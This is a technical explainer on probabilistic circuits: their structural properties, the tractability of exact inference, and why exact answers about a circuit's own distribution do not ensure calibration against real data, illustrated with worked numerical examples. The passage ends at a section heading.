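# Probabilistic circuits and calibrated uncertainty for AI systems: what exact inference guarantees and what it does not

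## Probabilistic circuits, exact inference and calibration

A probabilistic circuit is a machine-learning model that represents a probability distribution as a graph, with small distributions at the inputs followed by layers of weighted sums and products. This structure lets a computer answer many questions about the distribution exactly and quickly, which most other deep models do not allow. Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that when it gives many events a probability of 0.7, about 70% of them occur. Researchers often present circuits as a way to get trustworthy uncertainty estimates in AI systems, and their argument depends on how far exact inference also produces calibrated probabilities.

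### Joint distributions and queries

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, in *Probabilistic Circuits*, give the example of a Los Angeles commuter's navigation software, which models the weather, the time of day and whether each street has a traffic jam. The joint distribution assigns one number to each complete description, such as sunny weather at noon with a jam on Westwood Boulevard and nowhere else. Because time is continuous, that number is strictly a density, but the difference rarely matters here.

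The commuter mostly has other questions, which computer scientists call queries. A marginal query asks for the probability of a partial description, such as rain together with a jam on Westwood, regardless of what is happening elsewhere. A conditional query asks how probable one thing is given another, such as a jam on Westwood given that it is raining. A most-probable-state query asks for the most probable combination of values, usually with the observed values fixed.

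Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, gives a medical example that combines the first two. A doctor wants to infer a patient's cerebral blood flow from 20 EEG channels, but two of the sensors have dropped out. The right answer is the distribution of blood flow given the 18 remaining readings, averaged over all the values the two missing readings might have had.

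In principle, two rules of probability are enough to answer all of these queries. Summing the joint probabilities over all of a variable's values removes that variable, and dividing a joint probability by the probability of an observation conditions on that observation. But with 30 other streets, each jammed or clear, a marginal query about Westwood sums over more than a billion combinations, and each additional street doubles that number. A model is tractable for a kind of query if such queries can be computed without this exponential growth, in time polynomial in the model's size.

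Most deep models cannot. An ordinary classifier learns only the probability of a label given the features, so it has no answer to a question about one feature given the others. Autoregressive models, the family that includes standard language models, do represent a whole joint distribution, as a chain in which each item depends on the ones before it. They readily give the probability of a complete sentence. The probability that the tenth word is "rain", whatever the first nine are, would take a sum over every possible opening. Peharz finds the same gap in the other main families:

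- Variational autoencoders give only a lower bound on the log-probability of a data point.
- Normalizing flows give that probability density exactly, but not marginals or conditionals.
- Generative adversarial networks usually have no density to evaluate at all.
- Diffusion models, the leading image generators, need approximations for nearly every query.

This difficulty predates deep learning. In Bayesian networks, the classic graphical models of the 1980s, the probability of a complete assignment of values is easy to compute, but marginal queries are intractable in general. People using all these models therefore rely on sampling and other approximations, which Choi and colleagues say come with few or no guarantees.

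### Inputs, sums and products

A circuit has three types of node. An input node holds a simple distribution over one or a few variables, such as a bell curve or a biased coin flip. A product node multiplies its inputs, which treats the groups of variables below it as independent. A sum node takes a weighted average of its inputs, which mixes alternative distributions over the same variables, as if a hidden switch picked each one with probability equal to its weight. Alternating layers of sum and product nodes form a deep network whose final output is the joint probability.

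Poon and Domingos (2012), in *Sum-Product Networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand. It has two yes-or-no variables, here relabelled "rain" and "jam", and one sum node over three products:

| Component | Weight | Probability of rain | Probability of a jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The probability of rain and a jam is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.168. The same calculation with each jam input set to 1 gives the probability of rain alone, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. The inputs are set to 1 because the probabilities of a jam and of no jam add up to 1. Dividing the first result by the second gives the probability of a jam given rain, about 0.243. The most probable state is rain without a jam, with probability 0.522.

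Without any information about the weather, the probability of a jam is 0.25, so rain and jams are slightly dependent in this circuit. The dependence comes entirely from mixing the components, because rain and jams are independent within each component.

A probabilistic circuit answers a marginal query in one pass through its graph and a conditional query in two, however many combinations of values the ignored variables have. This saves an enormous amount of computation over summing those combinations one by one when there are hundreds of variables, though none when there are only two. It works only if the graph obeys certain structural rules, and finding the most probable state requires an additional rule.

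The idea goes back to arithmetic circuits, which Adnan Darwiche developed in the early 2000s to compile a Bayesian network into a reusable graph of sums and products. In 2011, Poon and Domingos built on that work and introduced the sum-product network, now the best-known kind of circuit. They proposed learning such a graph directly from data, without first building a Bayesian network. "Probabilistic circuit" is a later umbrella term for these and several related models.

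### Calibration, and why it is not enough

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration for a classifier in terms of its confidence, the probability it assigns to the label it chooses. If a model is calibrated, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. Perfect calibration requires accuracy to match confidence at every level of confidence.

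No finite test set can check that directly, since a model may never output exactly the same confidence twice. The usual workaround is to sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error is the weighted mean of the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, accₘ is the fraction correct in the bin and confₘ is the bin's average confidence. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 80% are correct, and 400 with confidence 0.6, of which 65% are correct. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Overconfidence and underconfidence both add to the error, but they can cancel within a bin.

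Guo and colleagues used this measure to show that the image classifiers of 2017 were more accurate than their predecessors but badly overconfident. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later model families were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

A forecaster can also achieve a low calibration error without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 0.3 probability of rain every morning is calibrated. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) uses this case to argue that calibration is only a minimal requirement.

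Proper scoring rules address this. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if forecasting the true probability minimizes the average penalty, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher average penalty. *U-Calibration* (2023) gives as a standard example the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Another is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Circuits usually learn by minimizing a version of the logarithmic score over whole data points.

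Suppose we compare the constant forecaster with two others over 100 days, 30 of them wet. The two others pick out the same 40 days as risky, and 24 of those turn out wet. Of the remaining 60 days, 6 are wet.

| Forecaster | Risky 40 days | Other 60 days | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Informed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.186 |

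The overconfident forecaster is miscalibrated but still beats the constant one because its forecasts are informative. The Brier score splits exactly into two parts. The first measures miscalibration (0.036 for the overconfident forecaster, zero for the others). The second measures how well the forecasts distinguish between days, which is called sharpness or refinement (0.21 for the constant forecaster, 0.15 for the other two). *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) derives such a split for proper scores in general.

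Calibration lets people predict the losses that will follow from acting on a forecast. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example of someone who loses 1 unit by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 units by getting caught in the rain without one. That person should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.25. Over the 100 days above, following the constant forecaster means carrying it every day, for a total loss of 70. The other two forecasters are sharper, and following either one reduces the loss to 34. But someone who trusted the overconfident forecaster would have expected to lose only 22, while the informed forecaster's calibrated probabilities give an expected loss of exactly 34.

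### Two kinds of uncertainty

A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean that the outcome is as random as a coin toss, or that the model has never seen a similar case. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, and the second epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model. In *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification*, a review for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Herold and von Gaisberg-Helfenberg list poor handling of epistemic uncertainty among the main weaknesses of deep learning. Their example is a self-driving car, which must distinguish sensor noise caused by rain from an object absent from its training data.

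The textbook distinction is that more information reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. In practice, as *Machine Learning* (2025) notes, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too simple for machine learning and that researchers use the two terms inconsistently. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) criticizes the use of reducibility as the test, citing earlier work that holds that the source of uncertainty is independent of whether it can be reduced. Drawn roughly, the distinction is still useful for circuits, because a circuit with fixed weights returns one number per query, which is not enough to tell how much the weights would have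 changed with different training data.

### Calibrated about what?

"Calibrated uncertainty for AI systems" covers two aims. The first is for a circuit to give calibrated probabilities about the kind of data it learned from, such as patients, traffic or images. To test this, one collects the cases where the circuit gave an event a probability of 0.2 and checks whether the event occurred in about a fifth of them.

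The other aim is for a circuit to give calibrated probabilities about what a deployed neural network will do. If the circuit gives a 0.2 chance that a chatbot will refuse a certain kind of request, the chatbot should refuse about a fifth of such requests. Calibration here does not depend on whether the refusals are right.

The conference tutorial *Probabilistic Circuits* (Vergari, Peharz and Choi, 2022) opens with questions that lean towards this second aim: what a model would recommend for a patient with missing records; how its predictions would shift if a protected attribute, such as sex, were different; and whether anyone can certify that no small change to an input will cause a wrong prediction. The tutorial expresses the first two as sums or averages over a distribution of inputs, and the third as an average over random noise.

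The tutorial's exact method for averaging a model's output over a learned distribution of inputs requires both the model and the distribution to be in circuit form, with matching structures. A commercial language model is not in that form, so someone has to train a circuit as a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network, or attach a circuit to part of the network.

Choi and colleagues point out that modern generative models have become harder to reason with as they have come closer to the true distribution, which partly defeats the purpose of having a distribution. They argue that circuits can be deep and expressive, with millions of parameters, and still answer queries exactly. Herold and von Gaisberg-Helfenberg extend the argument to uncertainty. When a sensor fails, a standard network typically needs a guess at the missing value, which it then treats as a reading, whereas a circuit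 averages over the possible values. The same circuit can also predict a symptom from a disease or a disease from a symptom without retraining. They describe this as a move from approximate guesses to "rigorous, mathematically guaranteed derivations".

Choi and colleagues define exact inference as giving answers "faithful to the model's distribution", so the guarantee covers only that distribution, which is estimated from finite data during training. Peharz, who has worked on circuits for a decade, says that if the model strays too far from reality, its inferences are worthless, "garbage in, garbage out". In the EEG case, he says, nothing can improve on the computed answer provided that the joint distribution is true or close to it, the readings are all the information available, and the calculation is exact. A circuit ensures that the calculation is exact, but the other two conditions depend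 on the data and the modelling.

*Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* acknowledges that training fits the joint distribution as a whole, and that a good overall fit does not guarantee that the conditional probabilities people use are calibrated.

The rain-and-jam circuit gives the probability of a jam on a rainy day as 0.243. If the city has jams on 60% of its rainy days, that answer is still exact for the circuit's distribution, but it greatly underestimates the real risk of a jam. Similarly, a surrogate for a neural network can give exact answers about its own distribution that are inaccurate for the network.

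## What the theorems guarantee: exact answers about the circuit's own distribution

A circuit's answers are exact because of the structure of its graph. In *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference*, Vergari, Choi and colleagues (2021) worked out which structures allow which operations, how much computation each operation takes, and which operations become hard without the right structure. The main structural properties are smoothness, decomposability, determinism and structured decomposability.

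A small circuit is enough to show what each property does. Suppose a machine has two warning lights, A and B, and may or may not fail within the week (F). The circuit has one sum node over two products:

| Component | Weight | P(A) | P(B) | P(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The circuit has no variable for wear, but its first component can naturally be read as machines in good condition and its second as worn ones. The size of a circuit is its number of edges. This one has eight, with two into the sum node and three into each product.

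### Smoothness and decomposability

The scope of a node is the set of variables that appear below it. A circuit is smooth if the inputs of each sum node all have the same scope. It is decomposable if no two inputs of the same product node share a variable. The two-warnings circuit is both, since each product covers A, B and F and has a separate input for each variable.

Together these properties make marginal queries tractable. Suppose we want the probability that A is lit and the machine fails, and we do not know the state of B. By definition, this is the joint probability with B lit plus the joint probability with B unlit. Addition can happen in any order, so the sum over B can move inside the sum node:

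Σ_B [0.8 × p₁(A, B, F) + 0.2 × p₂(A, B, F)] = 0.8 × Σ_B p₁(A, B, F) + 0.2 × Σ_B p₂(A, B, F)

Within each product, only one factor depends on B, so the others come out in front:

Σ_B p₁(A) × p₁(B) × p₁(F) = p₁(A) × p₁(F) × Σ_B p₁(B) = p₁(A) × p₁(F)

The sum over B has now reached a single input node, where it equals 1. In a deeper circuit the same two steps repeat at every layer until all the sums over ignored variables have reached the inputs. Continuous variables work the same way, with integrals in place of sums. (Even here "exact" needs a small qualification. The probability that a bell-curve variable falls in some interval has no closed formula, so the input node uses a very accurate numerical approximation.)

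The computer evaluates each node once and reuses the result wherever it is needed, so the time grows linearly with the number of edges. This matters because a deep circuit can be exponentially smaller than the flat mixture it represents. For example, Choi and colleagues draw a circuit over four variables whose nine sum nodes unroll into a mixture of 32 products.

Without smoothness or decomposability, a single pass can return the wrong sum. If the second product had no input for B, the circuit would not be smooth. Its values over all eight combinations of A, B and F would add up to 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2, because the second product would count once for B lit and again for B unlit. A single pass with every input set to 1 would still return 1. If a product node multiplied the two components' inputs for A, the circuit would not be decomposable. The correct sum over A would be 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 ×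 0.3 = 0.34, but a single pass would again return 1.

Choi and colleagues prove that a single pass gives the right marginals for every choice of weights and input distributions if and only if the graph is smooth and decomposable. A decomposable circuit over discrete variables can be made smooth efficiently by adding inputs that equal 1 for every value of the missing variable. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can make every non-decomposable circuit decomposable.

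### The two-warnings circuit by hand

Each row of the next table corresponds to one pass through the circuit. Any variable that does not appear in the event contributes a factor of 1.

| Event | First component | Second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.14 |
| A | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.22 |
| A and F | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.004 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.07 | 0.074 |
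| A and B | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.016 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084 | 0.1 |
| A, B and F | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0008 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.042 | 0.0428 |

With no information about the lights, the probability of failure is 0.14. If A is lit and nobody has checked B, it is 0.074 / 0.22 = 0.336. If both are lit, it is 0.0428 / 0.1 = 0.428.

The rise comes from the second component's share of the total, which starts at 0.2 and increases to 0.14 / 0.22 = 0.636 once A is lit and 0.84 once B is lit too. As in the rain-and-jam circuit, all the dependence comes from mixing the components, so a warning changes the probability of failure only by changing the probability that the machine belongs to the second group.

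### Missing inputs and unplanned questions

The middle query, with A lit and B unknown, is the broken-sensor case, and it shows how guessing a missing reading can distort the answer. When A is lit, B is unlit in 0.12 / 0.22, or about 55%, of cases, so a system that fills in the most likely value would treat B as unlit. It would then use the circuit's probability of failure with A lit and B unlit, which is 0.0312 / 0.12 = 0.26, well below the correct 0.336. Drawing many values of B at random and averaging the results would get close to 0.336, but the circuit computes it directly.

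*Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* describes the distribution as becoming flatter when a reading is missing, in proportion to the information lost, which is true on average but not in every case. If the unread light B is lit, reading it makes the distribution flatter, because the probability of failure moves from 0.336 to 0.428, closer to 0.5.

Summing over B also assumes that the absence of a reading is uninformative. If B's sensor tends to break on worn machines, a broken sensor is evidence of wear, and the circuit would need another variable to account for it.

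The same circuit also gives the probability that A was lit, given that the machine failed, which is 0.074 / 0.14 = 0.529. With 20 variables, there are more than ten million ways to choose one variable to predict and a set of others to observe, and one circuit can answer all of these queries. In a 2020 tutorial, Choi and colleagues show a single sum-product network filling in photographs of faces with one half covered. The same network can fill in any other patch without retraining.

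All these answers come from one joint distribution, so they are coherent, meaning that together they obey the laws of probability. The 0.336 for A alone has to be the average of the answers with B lit and B unlit, weighted by how likely each state of B is: 0.455 × 0.428 + 0.545 × 0.26 = 0.336. Separately trained classifiers don't have this constraint, so one trained on A alone and another trained on both lights could easily give three numbers that no single distribution would produce.

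### The most probable state

A mechanic might prefer a single best guess about the state of the whole machine to a list of probabilities. Finding the most probable state means maximizing over variables instead of summing over them, as a marginal query does. Smoothness and decomposability are enough for marginal queries but not for this maximization.

A product node's factors share no variables, so each can be maximized separately. Maximizing each component separately can fail at a sum node, because the components may peak at different states. In the two-warnings circuit, the first component peaks when both lights are off and the machine works, at 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.547. The second peaks when both lights are on, at 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.042. Adding the peaks gives 0.589, but the most probable state (lights off, no failure) has probability 0.559. Choi and colleagues find a wider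 gap in an example with two bell curves, where adding the peaks gives 0.212 and the true maximum is 0.161.

Determinism removes this problem. A sum node is deterministic if at most one of its inputs is non-zero for any complete state. A node that splits on whether A is lit is an example: one input is zero whenever A is off and the other is zero whenever A is on. The weighted sum then always equals its one non-zero term, so the maximum can pass through it:

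max over x of Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(x) = max over i of [wᵢ × max over x of pᵢ(x)]

One pass up the circuit, with each sum replaced by a maximum, gives the highest probability of any state. A second pass back down, choosing the input that gave each maximum, recovers that state.

The two-warnings circuit is not deterministic, since both of its components give every state nonzero probability. With only three variables, a computer can still find the most probable state by checking all eight. But *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Conaty, Mauá and de Campos, 2017) proves that this problem is NP-hard in general, even for circuits of exactly this shape, one sum over products of single-variable inputs. No polynomial-time method for it exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

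Their proof turns a known hard problem into a circuit. The problem is to find the largest guest list on which no two people are on bad terms. For each person, the circuit has a yes-or-no variable for whether they attend, and a product. The product is zero unless that person attends and everyone they are on bad terms with stays away, and it treats the remaining people as fair coin flips. Conaty and colleagues weight the products so that each non-zero one adds the same amount to a guest list's probability. The most probable state is then the largest compatible guest list, so a fast method for finding the most probable state would also solve the hard problem.

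Approximation helps only a little. One method finds the most probable state of each component separately and keeps the best of these. For this shape of circuit, the result's probability is always at least the true maximum divided by the number of components, so at least half the maximum for the two-warnings circuit. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP, and with one more layer of nodes the worst case becomes exponentially bad.

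These are worst cases, though. *Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Mei, Jiang and Tu, 2017) presents an exact solver that ran reasonably fast on circuits with up to about 1,000 variables and 150,000 edges. Many circuits of practical size may therefore be manageable, but without determinism this can't be guaranteed in advance.

Marginal MAP queries, which find the most probable values of some variables after summing over others, are harder still. Suppose we add a variable to the two-warnings circuit that records whether the machine is worn. The sum node becomes deterministic, because a complete state now includes the wear and makes one of the two products zero. The most probable combination of all four variables is then easy to find. But a mechanic who wants the most probable combination of lights and failure, regardless of wear, has to sum out the wear first, which gives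 back the original circuit and its hard maximization.

A stricter property, marginal determinism, makes these queries tractable. At each sum node that involves the queried variables, their values alone must leave at most one non-zero input. But a circuit that has this property for one set of queried variables may not have it for another. Choi and colleagues show that if a circuit has the property for every possible set, and gives every state some probability, then all its variables must be independent, so it could not use warning lights to predict failures.

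### Multiplying circuits

Some queries involve two functions, such as a model's average output over a distribution of inputs. If the model and the distribution are both circuits, computing this average means multiplying them and summing the product over all the variables. This is tractable only if the product is a decomposable circuit of manageable size.

Two sum nodes are always easy to multiply, by pairing each input of one with each input of the other. Two product nodes are easy to multiply only if they split their variables in the same way. If one is p₁(A, B) × p₂(F) and the other is q₁(A, B) × q₂(F), their product regroups into a part for A and B and a part for F. If the second is q₁(A) × q₂(B, F) instead, the product can't be separated into parts with no shared variables, because B is in the same factor as A in one circuit and the same factor as F in the other.

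A circuit is structured-decomposable if all its product nodes with the same scope split it the same way. A single tree of variables, called a vtree, then describes every split in the circuit. Vergari and colleagues prove that if two circuits are compatible, which usually means they share such a tree, multiplying them takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. Without compatibility the problem is #P-hard, even if each circuit has its own tree and both are deterministic. (#P-hard problems involve counting solutions, and are at least as hard as NP-hard ones.) Compatibility is sufficient but not strictly necessary. In *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits*, Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2024) note that some mismatched circuits can be efficiently restructured to become compatible.

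The two-warnings circuit is compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit over the same variables, because its products split all the way down to single variables, which can be regrouped to fit any tree. We can multiply it by itself to find the probability that two machines, drawn independently, show the same lights and the same outcome. There are three distinct pairs of components:

- First with first: 0.64 × 0.82 × 0.68 × 0.905 = 0.323
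- Second with second: 0.04 × 0.58 × 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.006
- First with second, in either order: 0.32 × 0.34 × 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.024

The first number in each line comes from the weights, and the other three are the probabilities that the two machines agree on A, on B and on F. The total is 0.353. Squaring the probabilities of all eight states and adding them up gives the same result.

Some standard measures of uncertainty, such as Shannon entropy and KL divergence, also need determinism because they contain logarithms. Shannon entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of the probabilities that two distributions assign, and could measure how much traffic on rainy days differs from traffic on sunny days. The logarithm of a sum does not break into simpler pieces unless only one term is non-zero, in which case it is the logarithm of that term. *Compositional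 Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) groups maximization, powers and logarithms as operations that depend on determinism. Whole-number powers are a partial exception because they need only repeated multiplication.

### What each query costs

The table lists the main queries, the structure that makes each one tractable, and how running time grows with circuit size. For queries involving two circuits, m and n are their sizes.

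| Query | Structure needed | Time | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a complete state | None, if the circuit is normalized | One pass, linear | – |
| Marginal probability | Smooth, decomposable | One pass, linear | #P-hard in general |
| Conditional probability | Smooth, decomposable | Two passes, linear | #P-hard in general |
| Mean or variance of a variable | Smooth, decomposable | Linear | No general guarantee |
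| Most probable state | Decomposable, deterministic | Two passes, linear | NP-hard without determinism |
| Marginal MAP | Smooth, decomposable, marginally deterministic | Linear | NP-hard even for one sum over simple products |
| Average of one circuit over another | Compatible | m × n | #P-hard |
| Shannon entropy | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | Linear | coNP-hard without determinism |
| KL divergence | Compatible, both deterministic | m × n | #P-hard without determinism |

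The second and third rows usually matter most for calibration, and they need only the two weakest properties. A system that reports the probability of failure never has to find the most probable state.

In practice, even more complex queries can be fast. Vergari and colleagues learned deterministic, structured-decomposable circuits from 20 real datasets and computed entropies and divergences on them. Most calculations took less than a second. The slowest, a KL divergence on a DNA dataset, took just over a minute and produced an intermediate circuit with more than 3 million edges. The product of two deterministic circuits was usually only slightly bigger than the larger of the two, far below the theoretical limit of m × n.

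"Linear" always means linear in the size of the circuit, so inference can still be slow if a distribution needs an enormous circuit to represent it. Marginal queries on Bayesian networks are #P-hard, and turning a network into a circuit does not remove that difficulty. Even approximating these marginals to within a fixed relative error is NP-hard.

### What the theorem covers

By Choi and colleagues' theorem about marginals, if a circuit's graph is smooth and decomposable, a single pass computes the marginals of the distribution that the circuit encodes, for any choice of weights and input distributions. The proof uses only the rearrangement of sums and products above. Neither the theorem's premises nor its conclusion involves training data or the process that produced the data, so it holds equally for a circuit trained on a million machines and for one with random weights. Changing the weights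 of the two-warnings circuit from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5 raises the probability of failure given warning A from 0.336 to 0.1775 / 0.4 = 0.444, and the theorem guarantees that each answer is exact for its own circuit.

The KL divergence result has the same limit. It gives the exact divergence between two circuits, but we don't have a circuit for the process that makes real machines fail, so we can't use it to compute how far a model is from reality.

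## Why an exact answer can still be miscalibrated

The two-warnings circuit gives a failure probability of exactly 0.428 when both lights are lit. Suppose that in a real factory, 628 of every 1,000 machines with both lights lit fail. The arithmetic is correct, so the error must have entered earlier, when someone chose the circuit's graph or a training algorithm set its weights.

### Three sources of error

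Call the true distribution P. Let R be the closest distribution to P that the chosen graph can represent, and let Q be the one that training actually produced. Given some evidence e, meaning the observed values, a computer returns an answer a. The gap between the true probability of failure and that answer splits into three parts:

P(F | e) − a = [P(F | e) − R(F | e)] + [R(F | e) − Q(F | e)] + [Q(F | e) − a]

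In order, the brackets are representation error, learning error and inference error. Exact inference makes the inference error zero and leaves the other two alone. Together those two make up the effect of misspecification, the gap between the distribution a model encodes and the one that produces the data. (The brackets can have opposite signs. A sloppy approximation that returned 0.5 would be closer to 0.628 than the exact answer is, though only by luck.)

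More data doesn't reduce representation error. Leland and Choi (2025) point out in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* that if no circuit in a family comes within some distance of a distribution, no learning algorithm confined to that family can find one that does.

Learning error shrinks with more data. Aden-Ali and Ashtiani (2019), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Sum-Product Networks*, measured it by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They proved that for a tree-shaped sum-product network with a fixed graph, getting within distance ε of the truth with high probability takes about (number of parameters) / ε² samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the distance therefore takes about four times as much data, and deep networks need no more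 data than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. The theorem assumes that the network family contains the true distribution, so representation error is zero. It also concerns what some learning method could achieve, and standard training may do worse.

In *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025) used standard training to fit a large circuit to 5% of a dataset of points along a spiral. The training loss kept falling while the validation loss rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting. They found that the circuit had settled in a sharp optimum, where small changes to the weights change the likelihood a lot. When circuits were trained on only 1% of the data, adding a penalty for sharpness reduced the test loss by an average of 50% on eight synthetic datasets and 7% on 20 real ones. With all the data, the penalty made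 the results on the real datasets very slightly worse.

Removing inference error is still useful, partly because it makes other errors easier to diagnose. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) tested statistical checks on probabilistic programs written by language models. Such programs usually need approximate inference, and when the approximation was poor, the checks flagged correctly specified programs as faulty. A circuit's answers are exact, so if they conflict with plenty of good data, the circuit's distribution is wrong.

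### Every circuit is calibrated on its own samples

If we draw 10,000 machines from the two-warnings circuit itself, about 1,000 will have both lights lit and about 428 of those will fail. The same works for any circuit and any query. Take all the evidence e for which the circuit gives a failure probability of p. In data drawn from Q, the fraction of these cases that fail is

Σ Q(e) × Q(F | e) / Σ Q(e) = Σ Q(e) × p / Σ Q(e) = p

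Even a circuit with random weights passes a calibration test on its own samples. Such a test can expose a programming bug, but passing it is no evidence that the circuit is calibrated for real machines.

Statisticians have known a version of this result for human forecasters since 1982. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid considered someone who gives a probability of rain for the next day, every day, and sees each outcome before making the next forecast. The forecaster is coherent, so all the forecasts come from one joint distribution, conditioned on what has happened so far. Dawid proved that the difference between the average forecast and the fraction of wet days converges to zero over any infinite series of days chosen by a rule that uses only information available before each day's weather. This convergence has probability one under the forecaster's own distribution.

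The proof works because, under that distribution, each day's outcome minus its forecast has mean zero given everything before it. The differences behave like winnings from a long series of fair bets with limited stakes, so their average tends to zero.

The calibration guarantee holds only under the forecaster's own distribution. In a comment printed with the article, Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on even-numbered ones. This person is coherent, and so must be certain of being calibrated, but one of their forecasts would probably be wrong within days.

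A deployed circuit with fixed weights doesn't get the daily feedback that Dawid's forecaster gets. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) report in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. A circuit with fixed weights meets that condition because it models each new machine as an independent draw from the same distribution.

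Dawid also explains when forecasts will actually be calibrated. If the model includes the true distribution and the forecaster's starting beliefs don't rule it out, then under mild conditions the forecasts approach the true probabilities as data accumulate. Otherwise, a forecaster can be calibrated on some selections of cases and badly off on others. Dawid's example is a forecaster who treats the days as independent, with a constant but unknown chance of rain. After r wet days out of n, the forecast is (r + 1) / (n + 2), which approaches the overall frequency of rain. If it rains on 30% of all days but on 60% of days that follow a wet one, the forecaster ends up announcing about 0.3 every day, which is calibrated overall but half the true probability after a wet day.

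In Dawid's view, people tentatively use statistical systems, such as one that diagnoses patients, and modify or discard them when there is clear evidence of miscalibration. Dawid doubted that any coherent distribution could be immune to miscalibration, and Oakes (1985) proved that none is. For example, if it rained whenever the forecast probability of rain was below 0.5 and stayed dry otherwise, any fixed forecasting rule would be miscalibrated. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts this way, but a guarantee of calibration still has to assume something about the data.

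### Right about every pair, wrong about all three

The 628 failures come from a true distribution very close to the circuit's. Each combination of A, B and F has a true probability 0.02 higher than the circuit's if an odd number of the three are true, and 0.02 lower otherwise.

The probability of any pair of values, such as A lit and the machine failing, is a sum over the two states of the remaining variable. One of those states gains 0.02 and the other loses 0.02, so every pairwise probability stays the same. In particular, the probability of failure given A alone is still 0.336, and the circuit gets it right. The conditionals on both lights are another matter:

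| Lights lit | Machines per 10,000 | Circuit's probability of failure | Predicted failures | True failures | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,000 | 0.428 | 428 | 628 | 0.628 |
| A only | 1,200 | 0.26 | 312 | 112 | 0.093 |
| B only | 1,800 | 0.14 | 252 | 52 | 0.029 |
| Neither | 6,000 | 0.068 | 408 | 608 | 0.101 |

For a mechanic who reads only light A, the circuit is perfectly calibrated. Of the 2,200 machines with A lit, 740 fail, as predicted. A mechanic who reads both lights will find a calibration error of 0.08, because each row is off by 200 machines in 10,000. The circuit's answers are exact in both cases. The total variation distance is also 0.08, which is half the sum of the eight differences of 0.02.

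More data can't fix this, because no choice of weights and inputs for this graph gives the true distribution. Suppose the two components have weights 1 − w and w, and their probabilities for A, B and F differ by a, b and f. The covariance of A and B is w(1 − w)ab, and the covariances of the other two pairs have the same form. The expected product of all three variables' deviations from their means is w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)abf. Matching the true values of all four quantities requires w ≈ 0.045 and a ≈ 1.16, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A bigger graph with four products, one for each combination of the lights, can represent the true distribution exactly.

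Someone has to notice the problem first, though, and checking each variable and each pair of variables would not reveal it. *Calibration, Not Compilation* reports a similar failure in its experiments, where the checks largely missed one kind of modelling error because it reproduced the statistics they tracked.

### What a close fit guarantees

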